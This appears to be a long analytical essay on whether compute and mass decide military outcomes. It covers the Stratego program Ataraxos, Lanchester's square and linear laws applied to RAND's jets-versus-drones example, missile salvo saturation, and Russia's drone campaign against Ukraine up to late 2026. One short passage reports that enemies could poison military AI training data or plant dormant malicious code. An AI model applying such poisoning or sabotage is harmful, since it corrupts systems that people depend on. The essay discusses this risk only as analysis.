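
The main training run took 16 H100 GPUs one week, and training a second network took four of them four days, for a total of 128 GPU-days. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of the main run at roughly 1/500 of the earlier effort's. It also used about 1/30 as many games, so each game must have cost about 1/17 as much. Their simulator, which updates millions of board positions per second, accounts for some of the lower cost per game, and newer hardware may account for some too. The smaller number of games is better evidence of a better method than the lower cost per game.

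The world champion was Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. He played the 20 games over three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. He still took only 15% of the points. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won 2 of their 40 games against the program. Researchers exposed KataGo's weakness by training a program specifically to beat it. Ataraxos did not face such a program in these games, so it could have a similar weakness.

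### What the cheaper program did differently

Ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. DeepNash and Ataraxos both change the learning rule to reduce this cycling. Ataraxos penalises straying from random play and limits how far each update can change its strategy. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink later in training. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its choices became too predictable. It then had little capacity to learn more and was often easy to exploit.

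The bigger change was search during play. A chess program can search from the position on the board, but a Stratego player does not know the full position, so Ataraxos uses a separate *belief network*, trained on the program's own games, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against them and adjusts the probability of choosing each move for that decision only. It then picks a move at random using those probabilities. Against Niemeijer, each search used 1,000 trial continuations of up to 40 plies and took about 1.26 seconds.

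Adding compute alone also helped once this method existed. Longer searches with more continuations made Ataraxos stronger, and a version that the team trained without spreading the work over several processors was substantially weaker. DeepNash did not search, so it could not have used extra time during a game in the same way.

Wrong assumptions about hidden information can limit the benefit of training. In another smaller run, the researchers replaced the learned starting arrangements with completely random ones. The program's rating rose much less during training, partly because random arrangements are weak and partly because the program learned to expect the wrong pieces behind the enemy's lines.

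Other games give similar results. In two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, Ataraxos set a record with about a hundredth of the compute used by the previous best program. Generals.io also hides information from its players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the game's two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Games with a lot of hidden information therefore don't require a lot of compute, provided the method suits them.

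Strong play does not remove the uncertainty. Good Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so competent players beat top players more often than they do in chess. Stratego also has fixed rules, so Ataraxos could generate 163 million games without studying any particular opponent. Sokota and colleagues claim practical usefulness only for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. An army rarely has such a simulator for a war, so it depends more on data about what the enemy has done.

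### Data that go out of date

Some military data go out of date within minutes, and faster computers help most when calculation causes most of the delay. A vehicle that can drive at 30 km/h in any direction may be anywhere within an area of 79 square kilometres ten minutes after it is photographed. If faster computers cut the analysis from ten minutes to one, the area shrinks to 0.8 square kilometres. But if the photograph was already an hour old when the analysis began, the same improvement only reduces the area from about 3,800 square kilometres to 2,900.

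Grossman and Goldman describe the Real Time Regional Gateway, which the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images, reports from the ground and material from raids, and processed them locally. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach soldiers then arrived in hours or even minutes. The improvement came from new data and a shorter route to soldiers as well as from computing, so it doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

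Knowledge of how an enemy behaves lasts longer, but an adaptive enemy can make that obsolete too. Suppose an army collects *n* examples of enemy behaviour each month, and each example keeps a fraction *r* of its value from one month to the next. However many years the army goes on collecting, its whole archive is never worth more than

n / (1 − r)

fresh examples. With 1,000 new examples a month and r = 0.9, the limit is 10,000. If the enemy changes faster and *r* falls to 0.5, the limit is 2,000. A larger model then runs into the same obstacle as one that has run out of text: the data term in its loss stops shrinking. Compute can still help the army retrain more often, so that its model makes use of new examples sooner.

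Grossman and Goldman give examples of data and models going out of date. Large language models take months to train, so many are out of date on current events. A change of equipment can make a whole type of data useless. Records of drones' radio signals don't help find drones steered through fibre-optic cables, which Russia used to regain an advantage in 2025. Grossman and Goldman recommend updating some models, such as those that detect cyber threats, daily or even hourly. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but Grossman and Goldman don't measure how much accuracy any military model has lost, so the values of *r* above are only illustrations.

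An enemy can also damage the data on purpose. Grossman and Goldman suggest that an enemy could poison a military's data, or hide malicious code in its computer systems in peacetime and activate it when a war starts. Militaries take much of their information from the open internet, and another article in War on the Rocks warns that AI agents will fill it with synthetic content and fake news at unprecedented speed. The article recommends that militaries use their own agents to identify this material, so both sides would be using compute.

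False data can do more harm than missing data. In the decoy example, suppose the enemy learns how the heat sensor works, then heats most of the decoys and cools most of the real vehicles. The sensor now flags 1 of the 10 real vehicles and 81 of the 90 decoys, so the share of flagged objects that are real falls from half to about 1%. More training on the old heat readings would only make a model more confident in a rule that no longer holds.

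This trick is easy to notice because the number of flags jumps from 18 to 82 and almost every strike hits a decoy. The analyst can then reverse the rule, since 9 of the 18 unflagged vehicles are real. A more careful enemy would heat a random half of the real vehicles and a random half of the decoys, so that the flags no longer helped the analyst tell them apart.

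## Numbers against quality in models of combat

An army that can tell real vehicles from decoys still has to destroy the real ones, and there may be more of those than its best weapons can handle. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote simple equations for this problem. Analysts still use them to compare a small force of excellent weapons with a large force of mediocre ones, and the equations now appear in arguments about how AI will change air combat.

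### The square law and the linear law

Suppose one side has *A* aircraft and the other has *B*. Each of the *A* aircraft destroys *a* enemies per minute, and each of the *B* aircraft destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −b·B

dB/dt = −a·A

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. In a lecture on air combat from the University of Oxford, the mathematician Niall MacKay explains how to get from these equations to a rule about who wins. Dividing the first by the second removes time and gives a·A·dA = b·B·dB. Adding up these small changes over the whole battle shows that

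a·A² − b·B² = constant

Under Lanchester's **square law**, the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. The difference between the two sides' products stays constant during the battle and determines how many of the winner's units survive. If 200 aircraft fight 100 of equal quality, the larger force destroys all 100 and ends with √(200² − 100²), or about 173, a loss of 27. Numbers are squared because a larger force destroys enemies faster and also takes longer to wear down.

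The law requires every aircraft to be able to find and shoot at an enemy at any moment, then switch to another as soon as the first is destroyed. Artillery firing blindly into an area doesn't meet this condition, because its shells hit more when there are more targets to hit. Losses then depend on the numbers on both sides:

dA/dt = −b·A·B

dB/dt = −a·A·B

The same division now gives a·A − b·B = constant, which is the **linear law**. It also describes a series of duels, as when soldiers fight hand to hand in a narrow pass and the extra men wait behind. Under the linear law, 200 fighters lose 100 men in defeating 100 equally effective opponents.

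### RAND's 300 jets and 950 drones

In their RAND report, Burdette and colleagues use the square law to argue that AI will favour quantity. In their example, as described by ScienceBlog, 300 autonomous jets meet 950 cheaper and simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone.

| | Jets' strength | Drones' strength | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | Drones | About 304 |
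| Linear law | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | Jets | About 194 |

Even under the square law, the swarm wins only narrowly, though ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time". It takes 900 drones to match the jets, and the swarm has 950. The jets would win if each were a little more than ten times as lethal as a drone.

The drones must also arrive together. If they attack in two waves of 475, the jets destroy the first wave and have about 255 aircraft left, then destroy the second and end with about 200. The same 950 drones lose because at most half of them are fighting at any moment.

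ScienceBlog says each jet can kill nine enemies for every jet lost. Under the square law, the jets achieve that ratio only when the two forces are equal in number. In RAND's battle, they destroy 646 drones and lose all 300 jets, or about 2.2 drones per jet. If they killed nine drones per loss regardless of the numbers, as the linear law assumes, they would destroy the whole swarm and lose about 106 jets. The winner therefore depends on whether a jet's advantage shrinks when it is outnumbered.

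Compute can affect either quality or quantity in these equations. A larger model might make the same aircraft more effective by improving its aim or its choice of manoeuvres. Under the square law, making each aircraft 50% more effective helps only as much as having 22% more aircraft. Software that replaces the pilot can increase the number of aircraft, because an air force no longer has to train someone for each one. However, replacing the pilot is a qualitative upgrade, and RAND's argument for mass depends more on that upgrade than on running the same software with more compute.

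### How much quality can make up for

RAND bases its 9:1 ratio on its estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet cancel that advantage, since 3² = 9. According to ScienceBlog, RAND also suggests that 9:1 is about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent of similar standing.

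Germany needed far more than that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets* says that by April 1944 German conventional fighters faced six or eight times as many American ones, and that the jet was meant to solve this problem. Under the square law, overcoming those odds takes fighters 36 to 64 times as good, so even a fleet of only Me 262s would have been too weak.

This history doesn't test the law. Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and many of its jets never saw combat. American pilots also learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets during takeoff or landing, when they were slow. A single ratio for lethality can't capture this, because the same aircraft was dangerous at full speed and nearly helpless when landing.

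One wartime pairing is also weak evidence for a general ceiling. *Geek of the week*, an Australian defence article in The Strategist, applies the square law to an earlier RAND analysis of an air war between the United States and China, with an American advantage of 27:1. At that ratio, the 300 jets would beat the 950 drones with about 238 jets left.

The Strategist nevertheless concludes that numbers matter most, followed by persistence and then technical quality. China could make up for lower-quality aircraft by fielding more of them. It would need 5.2 times as many as the United States to offset a 27:1 American advantage in quality, but only three times as many if it improved its own aircraft enough to cut that advantage to 9:1. Whether it should buy better aircraft or more of them depends on which costs less.

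### Whether mass is cheaper

In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than its opponent. RAND argues that autonomy could let that side field the larger force for less. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. The robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, which also saves weight. It also doesn't need to fly regularly to keep a pilot in practice, so an air force could store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally.

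The strength of the argument depends on how much numbers matter. Analysts often model a force's strength as its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers to the power *n*, and estimate *n*. The linear law has *n* = 1 and the square law has *n* = 2. The table shows how many drones it takes to match the 300 jets, and what they cost if each jet costs as much as a J-20.

| Exponent *n* | Drones needed | Cost, in crewed fighters |
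|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 574 |
| 1.5 | 1,298 | 276 |
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 191 |

The swarm is the cheaper choice if *n* is above about 1.4. RAND's 950 drones win only if *n* is above about 1.9, which is almost the full square law, so the broader cost argument can hold under a weaker law than RAND's example requires. Both calculations combine a price ratio from one pair of aircraft with a lethality ratio from another, so they only illustrate how the argument works.

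Prices may not stay low either. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that autonomous aircraft could be more affordable than crewed fighters, but notes that the cost of military systems tends to rise faster than inflation. If the robotic fighter's price doubled, the 900 drones would cost as much as 383 crewed fighters, and they would no longer be the cheaper force, even under the square law. ScienceBlog reports that RAND warns the Pentagon against loading every drone with expensive features.

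Purchase prices leave out other costs that could favour the drones. CSIS cites a 2023 estimate of $1.58 trillion for keeping the F-35, an advanced American fighter, in service over its lifetime. Drones kept in storage should need much less upkeep, though flying them on daily patrols would lose much of that saving.

### Saturating a missile defence

Lanchester's equations describe a battle in which both sides lose aircraft gradually. Missile attacks often work differently, because a defence may stop every missile up to its capacity and none beyond it. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a model for fleets that fire missiles at each other in salvos, or groups launched together. In its simplest form,

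ships lost = (missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed per ship

The result can't fall below zero or exceed the number of ships. Suppose a fleet has ten ships, each of which can stop four missiles and takes two hits to put out of action. Together, the ships can stop 40 missiles.

| Missiles fired together | Missiles that get through | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
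| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 |

**Saturation** means sending more attackers at once than a defence can engage. Here it happens at the 41st missile, and the first 40 have no effect. An attacker who has fired 30 missiles without result might conclude that the defence is impenetrable, even though 60 would have put every ship out of action.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern for repeated independent attempts, where the earliest attempts add the most to the chance of success. The difference is due to timing. If the attacker fires 60 missiles in two salvos of 30 and the ships can reload in between, none get through. Software that makes all 60 arrive at the same moment would change the result without adding missiles, so better coordination could matter a great deal here.

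Real thresholds are less sharp. Suppose the fleet can fire 40 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting. Against 30 missiles, it can fire twice at ten of them and once at the rest, and about 4 get through. Against 60, it can fire at only 40, once each, and about 28 get through. Small attacks now do some damage, but doubling the attack from 30 missiles to 60 still multiplies the number that get through by more than six.

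The defender can raise the threshold. If each ship can stop six missiles instead of four, the salvo of 60 achieves no more than the salvo of 30 did before. The attacker then needs 20 more missiles to do the same damage as before, so the outcome depends on whether it is cheaper to add missiles or defenses.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses both Lanchester's laws and Hughes's equations to explain why cheap drones have had such an effect in Ukraine. Davis also cites Jevons's paradox, that total use of a resource may rise when it becomes cheaper to use, and expects the production of cheap, accurate weapons to accelerate. His argument holds in the salvo model where a swarm can exceed the defence's capacity. Below that point, cheap drones are useful mainly because they use up interceptors.

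### Tests against real battles

Air combat does not fit the square law well, which is a problem for RAND's example. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war between the United States and Japan, and the Korean War do not show the advantage that the law predicts from concentrating aircraft. Data on individual engagements in Vietnam suggest that massing aircraft can even harm one of the sides. A likely reason is that pilots in a crowded fight can't all find a target at once, and a larger formation gives the enemy more targets.

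Autonomous aircraft might come closer to meeting the law's conditions. If they shared everything their sensors detected and divided the targets among themselves, more of them could shoot at any moment. That is a reason to expect a higher exponent than in past air wars, but the prediction has not been tested in battle.

Results from land warfare are mixed. The best-known success is J. H. Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which applied the square law to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. The equations matched the daily number of American troops very closely when each dug-in Japanese defender was treated as about five times as effective as each attacker. But Engel had no daily record of Japanese losses, and he estimated both sides' effectiveness from the same battle he used to test the equations.

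Later researchers had better data. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily figures for both sides in two large battles of the Second World War. None of the basic laws fitted well, and many different versions of them fitted about equally. An analyst can't work out from such data which exponent to use for the next war.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the outcome of a battle depends heavily on *force employment*, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Since the First World War, successful armies have spread out, used cover, combined movement with fire that keeps the enemy from shooting back, and held reserves well behind the front. These methods expose few targets, so the enemy's numbers and firepower matter much less, and an army that doesn't use them can lose very quickly.

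In July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen with heavy bomber support and a large advantage in tanks. German defenders arranged in depth stopped them from breaking through. In 1991, by contrast, many Iraqi crews in Kuwait and southern Iraq put their vehicles behind walls of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. The walls showed American gunners where to aim and did not stop their shells. Biddle attributes the very low American losses to advanced weapons combined with mistakes of this kind.

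Biddle's argument helps explain why one formula can't fit every battle. Troops in the open are clear targets, so fighting there comes close to the conditions of the square law. Once they take cover, the enemy has to search for them or fire into an area, and numbers count for less. Drones may weaken this protection, because a camera overhead can see behind a wall and follow a soldier who moves. Biddle's cases predate cheap drones, although he has since argued that dispersion and cover still explain much of the fighting in Ukraine.

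### The case for scarce, advanced weapons

American planners had this dispute in the 1980s, as Lambeth recounts in *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning*. A group of self-described military reformers wanted larger numbers of simple, reliable fighters such as the F-5 and F-20. Their opponents preferred the F-15, which had long-range radar and missiles. Lambeth calls this summary of the debate much oversimplified.

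*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Washington research centre CSBA, argues for keeping some costly weapons. Its main reason is *virtual attrition*, the reduction in an enemy's effectiveness that a weapon causes without destroying anything, which a count of losses leaves out. For example, if a long-range missile might shoot down refuelling aircraft, their owner has to keep them farther back, so the fighters that depend on them have less time over the battlefield.

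A small amount of virtual attrition could decide RAND's example. Suppose the owner of the 950 drones keeps a tenth of them back to guard its airfields, only because the jets might attack them, which leaves 855 for the battle. The square law then gives the drones a strength of 731,025 and the jets 810,000, so the jets win with about 94 left. A larger swarm could easily spare a tenth of its drones and still win. Cheap drones can cause virtual attrition too, since they also force an enemy to guard its bases.

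CSBA accepts that cheap weapons help make up for limits on the size of the American military, but warns against letting enthusiasm for them turn into prejudice against expensive ones. Burdette and colleagues also expect expensive weapons to keep important roles, and claim a growing cost advantage for cheap uncrewed systems only in some applications. The two sides differ mostly over how to split a budget between cheap and expensive weapons. A force might use a few advanced aircraft to find targets and threaten the enemy's bases while many cheap ones do most of the shooting. A model with a single effectiveness figure for each force can't represent that combination.

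### When the enemy adapts

Chinese military writers are making the same case for numbers. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises an article of 17 March 2026 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces. The article uses the square law to argue that large swarms of cheap drones could win through quantity and partly replace expensive precision weapons. Such swarms would depend on low costs, mass production, and supply lines that keep delivering drones to units.

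The Chinese authors also acknowledge that morale, command and training affect combat power and are hard to measure. Drones reduce the importance of some of these factors because they do not get tired or frightened, but the authors want people to keep making strategic judgements, setting objectives and dealing with sudden changes. McCauley thinks this reliance on human control could limit what the swarms achieve. The article shows what Chinese theorists are discussing, and McCauley treats a change in what China buys as only a possibility.

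In the PLA Daily argument, intelligent connections between the drones let them use their numbers. These connections also create a weakness that all the drones share. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre notes in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that jamming already works against drones in Ukraine, most of which had remote pilots in 2024. Lanchester's equations assume that a force loses aircraft gradually as the enemy shoots them down, but a jammer that cuts the drones' radio links can disable a whole swarm at once, even if the swarm is twice as large.

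Partial jamming can do almost as much harm. If the drones keep flying but can no longer share targets, several may chase the same jet while others find nothing to shoot at. The battle then moves from the square law towards the linear law, under which the 300 jets beat the 950 drones. The jets could have a similar effect by scattering, or by making the drones approach through a narrow gap a few at a time. An adaptive opponent can therefore change the formula's exponent as well as its inputs.

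Effectiveness also changes during a war, although both laws treat it as constant. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes continuous upgrades to Russian drones up to early 2026, including better antennas, more powerful warheads and clearer video. A Russian reconnaissance drone that works with the Lancet, an attack drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, can now detect, identify and track targets automatically.

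If the jets' owner finds a countermeasure that halves the effectiveness of every drone, each jet's advantage rises from 9:1 to 18:1, and matching 300 jets under the square law takes 1,273 drones instead of 900. Each further halving raises the number required by another 41%. Under the linear law, each halving doubles the number required. A side with fast factories may be able to keep up for a while, particularly if the square law holds, but no number of drones is enough if a countermeasure reduces their effectiveness to zero.

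Davis calls this kind of race the "Red Queen effect," after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Burdette and colleagues likewise advise the United States to plan for sophisticated and adaptive adversaries. They warn against using AI to reinforce existing approaches in the hope that an early lead will last. McCauley expects that if China did shift from costly weapons to swarms, its rivals would have to spend more on cheap ways to stop the swarms.

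## Massed drones against an air defence that adapts

Russia has attacked Ukraine with long-range drones since autumn 2022, and Ukraine's armed forces regularly publish how many they stop. The main weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it reaches its target. Russia builds its own version, the propeller-driven Geran-2, which flies at about 200 km/h or less. For most of the war, Russia launched these in growing numbers. In the summer of 2026, it began replacing them with faster, jet-powered versions. The campaign is one of the best-measured cases of an attacker first using more of the same weapon and then switching to a better one against an adaptive opponent, though it does not test compute directly.

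### Launches and interceptions since 2022

Russia's first waves of drones were small. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) describes an early attack on Kyiv by 28 drones, five of which hit the city. Kholodnova's *At night, the Russians attacked Ukraine with 38 Shahed drones* reports that Ukraine shot down 50 of 62 drones on two nights in September 2023. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) reports that launches grew from about 400 a month in 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

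The **interception rate** is the share of incoming drones or missiles that a defence stops by shooting them down or jamming them. The table shows how it has changed since early 2025.

| Period | Launched | Stopped | Not stopped | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 98% | about 100 | |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 | Russia: larger waves, better resistance to jamming |
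| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 | |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | Ukraine: interceptor drones in large numbers |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 | Russia: a few hundred jets |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 | Russia: about 1,500 jets |
| October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 | Russia: jets in the majority |
| 22–28 November 2026 | about 1,910 | 83% | about 325 | Ukraine: more jets stopped |

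The figures for May to July 2026 come from *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (2026) and *Vol XIX* (2026), two issues of a monthly newsletter by the data analyst Marcus Welsch. Most of the 2025 figures come from earlier issues (*Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*, 2025), published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and its partner Kyiv Dialogue. The last two rows are from Ukraine's General Staff. The October 2026 row counts only strike drones, while the other rows include decoys.

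### More of the same drone

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Russia increased its monthly drone launches by 42%, but the number that got through fell by 41%. If Ukraine had still stopped only 80%, about 1,500 of May's drones would have got through instead of 634.

Much of the improvement came from a new method, which Ukraine then scaled up. It began using the *interceptor drone*, a small, fast aircraft that chases an attack drone and destroys it by ramming it or exploding close by. *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports that interceptors flew almost 55% more sorties in March than in February and destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types in May. By the summer, they accounted for a third of all shoot-downs, according to taz's *Drohnenabwehr der Ukraine*.

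Russia's gains in 2025 did not come mainly from launching more drones either. It launched 36% more in October than in February, but about ten times as many got through. At February's interception rate, only about 140 of October's drones would have got through. Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more dangerous* reports that 404 got through in March and 424 in April, even though Russia launched about a third fewer in April.

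The newspaper attributes most of this to jet engines. But Russia used only 180 jet drones in all of 2025, according to *Nie jesteśmy w stanie ich dogonić* in the Polish outlet Geekweek. That is far too few to explain those figures. Komersant's *Air defense effectiveness is declining* lists several other causes for the low rates of autumn 2025, including bad weather, a shortage of interceptor missiles and new anti-jamming equipment on the drones. It also lists the larger number of attacks, so mass may have contributed.

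### The switch to jets

Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* counts about 450 fast drones in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. Russia launched fewer propeller drones over the same period, so total launches in July were 35% below May's, but about as many drones got through in both months. Welsch thinks launches probably fell mainly because factories were changing over to the new models, so Russia may not have intended to launch fewer drones in exchange for faster ones.

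Faster drones give defenders less time to respond. As Mölling explains in *Angriffswellen mit Jetdrohnen*, a drone covers 50 km in about 15 minutes at 200 km/h and in six minutes at 500 km/h. In that time, the defenders have to interpret the radar data, assign the target to a suitable weapon and fire.

The speed of jet drones also made many of Ukraine's interceptors nearly useless in a chase. According to Geekweek, an interceptor needs to be about 25% faster than its target. Suppose a jet drone flies at 300 km/h and an interceptor starts 5 km behind it. At 375 km/h, the interceptor catches up in four minutes, after flying 25 km. At 310 km/h, it needs half an hour and 155 km, and its battery runs out long before that. Buying ten times as many of the slower interceptors would not have solved this problem, so adding more of the same can fail for the defender as well as the attacker.

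Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones had partly recovered by the end of November. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026), reports destroying 1,460 jet drones in August, about 51% of the launches Reuters counted. President Zelensky put the rate at 57% in late September, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026). The General Staff reported 66% for October and 77.4% for the week of 22–28 November. The August figure is the least reliable because it combines two sources that may define a jet drone differently.

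### When a jet is worth its price

*Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 strike drones that month, or 75%. Ukraine stopped 89% of the conventional drones and 66% of the jet-powered ones, which implies that about 61% of the drones were jet-powered.

The November figures, from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*, give the number of jets directly:

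| 22–28 November 2026 | Jets | All other drones |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1,126 | about 785 |
| Stopped | 871 (77.4%) | about 714 (91%) |
| Not stopped | 255 (22.6%) | about 71 (9%) |

Jet drones made up 59% of the launches and 78% of the drones that Ukraine did not stop. A jet drone was about 2.5 times (22.6/9) as likely to get through as a conventional drone. In October, the ratio was about 3.1.

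If a drone costs *c* and gets through with probability *q*, the attacker pays an average of c/q for each one that gets through. A jet is therefore the better purchase if

price of jet / price of older drone < q(jet) / q(older drone)

At the November rates, a jet that does the same damage as an older drone is worth buying if it costs less than 2.5 times as much. If the older drone costs $35,000, a commonly quoted figure, the limit is about $88,000. Mölling says there is too little reliable data on unit costs to compare the cost of attack and defence, so nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether the jets meet this condition.

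How many older drones a jet is worth depends on how well the defence stops the older ones. In October 2025, when 20% of all drones got through, a jet with a 22.6% chance of getting through would have been worth only 1.1 of them. Ukraine's success against propeller drones made a faster, more expensive model attractive.

Factory capacity may matter more than price. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia can build about 3,000 jet drones a month. At October's rates, about 1,020 of them would get through. Getting as many propeller drones through would take about 9,300 launches, more than Russia has managed in any month.

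These ratios are averages for mixed attacks. The older drones keep radars, crews and weapons busy, which may help the jets get through. If Russia launched only jets, each might do worse than the November figures suggest.

### What the counts leave out

These interception rates all come from one side in the war, which has an interest in appearing successful. An independent check supports the direction of the change, though not the exact rates. Texty reconstructed flight paths from reports by volunteer and other monitoring channels. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026) reports that Texty found more than 630 drones over the capital between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. The average path over the city grew from 17 km to 30.5 km.

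Some of the apparent fall from 3.1 to 2.5 may be due to a change in what the General Staff counted. Russia sends cheap decoy drones, most of them without warheads, to draw fire away from the armed ones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that only 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched that month were strike drones. The "other drones" in the November table include decoys, while the October figures don't list any.

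A drone that Ukraine does not stop may still miss. In June 2026, Welsch counted 571 drones that got past the defences and 485 objects struck. UA.News reports in *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026) that Ukraine stopped 101 of 140 drones that night and that strikes hit 27 locations. Debris from downed drones fell on 13 more. The interception rate varied by type of drone. Ukraine stopped 55 of the 93 jet-powered drones (59%) and 46 of the 47 others, though a few drones were still in the air at the time of the report.

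### The case for mass

The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) argues that a large enough wave of drones will saturate any defence. It also argues that an attacker can exhaust the defender by launching drones that cost as little as $35,000 against interceptors that cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. When the article appeared in July 2025, about 20% of the drones were getting through on some nights.

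Welsch found that Ukraine stopped 93–96% of the drones in the major attacks of June and early July 2026, some with more than 600 drones in a night, compared with a monthly average of 90.1%. If large waves had saturated the defence, as in the salvo model, the interception rate should have been lowest on the busiest nights. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* found a similar pattern in 2025, when the share of drones that hit something was sometimes only about 3% during the largest attacks of June and July.

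This shows that 600 drones in a night were not enough to saturate the defences on the routes they flew. Larger waves aren't necessarily easier to stop, though. The largest are often aimed at heavily defended Kyiv, while smaller attacks often hit places near the border or the front, where the drones fly only a short distance over Ukrainian territory.

Interceptor drones also shifted the cost advantage from attacker to defender when the attacker uses propeller drones. The Sting, a typical Ukrainian model, costs about $2,300, so Ukraine could use fifteen of them on one $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than Russia. This excludes the cost of radars and crews, but the margin is wide. Jet-powered drones weaken the advantage because Ukraine has to use fighter aircraft and missiles against many of them. Mölling points out that Ukraine needs the same aircraft and missiles against cruise missiles.

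Exhausting Ukraine's defences has worked much better with ballistic missiles, which Ukraine can stop only with scarce and expensive interceptors such as the American Patriot. According to Welsch, Ukraine stopped 44% of the ballistic missiles in a major attack on 15 June 2026, 17% on 2 July and none on 6 July. He takes this as a sign that interceptors were running out. In July, missiles made up 7% of Russia's long-range launches but about 72% of the destructive power that got through.

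Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 show that maintaining a high interception rate can quickly deplete a defender's missiles. Wouters (2026), in a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, reports that Iran launched more than 300 missiles and 2,300 drones in the first twelve days, and that the defenders stopped around 90% of them. In the first four days, the United States used up roughly 30–40% of its stocks of THAAD and Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missiles. The attacks still destroyed a $1.1 billion radar in Qatar.

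Wouters concludes that quantity "clearly beats complexity" where drones are cheap and adaptable. However, THAAD and PAC-3 interceptors are mainly used against ballistic missiles, so Iran's few hundred missiles probably used up more of them than its drones did. The United States then began deploying 10,000 Merops interceptor drones at about $15,000 each, or $150 million in total, about the price of ten THAAD missiles. The defenders had been vulnerable to cheap drones partly because they had not yet deployed a cheap response.

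### Guidance that survives jamming

Ukraine jams both the satellite navigation of Russian drones and the radio links to their operators. Welsch reports that Russia's Geran-4 can now keep tracking a target after it loses contact with its operator, a capability similar to Ukraine's pixel-lock. The blogger austereaero writes in *The Shahed Is Evolving* that some versions of the newer Geran-5 may also correct their route by comparing the ground below with stored images.

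Smaller drones at the front went through a similar change. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes automatic guidance for the final approach and fibre-optic control cables as the two main answers to jamming.

The defenders also need onboard guidance to reduce their reliance on skilled pilots. In September 2025, pilots were still steering interceptors by hand, and an engineer told Ukrainska Pravda, in *Downing Shaheds as a hobby* (2025), that there was too much room for human error and that skilled pilots were very hard to find. Merops interceptors have the same kind of lock-on, which lets less skilled crews operate more of them, so a better method makes it easier to deploy more interceptors.

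Jet-powered drones make manual control even harder. Reuters reports that when Ukraine tested a new generation of interceptors in July 2026, many were difficult to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed. The Geran-5 is so fast that engineers want to intercept it from the front. If an interceptor flying at 400 km/h meets a drone flying at 500 km/h head-on, they close at 250 metres per second, so a pilot who first sees the target at 500 metres has two seconds to react.

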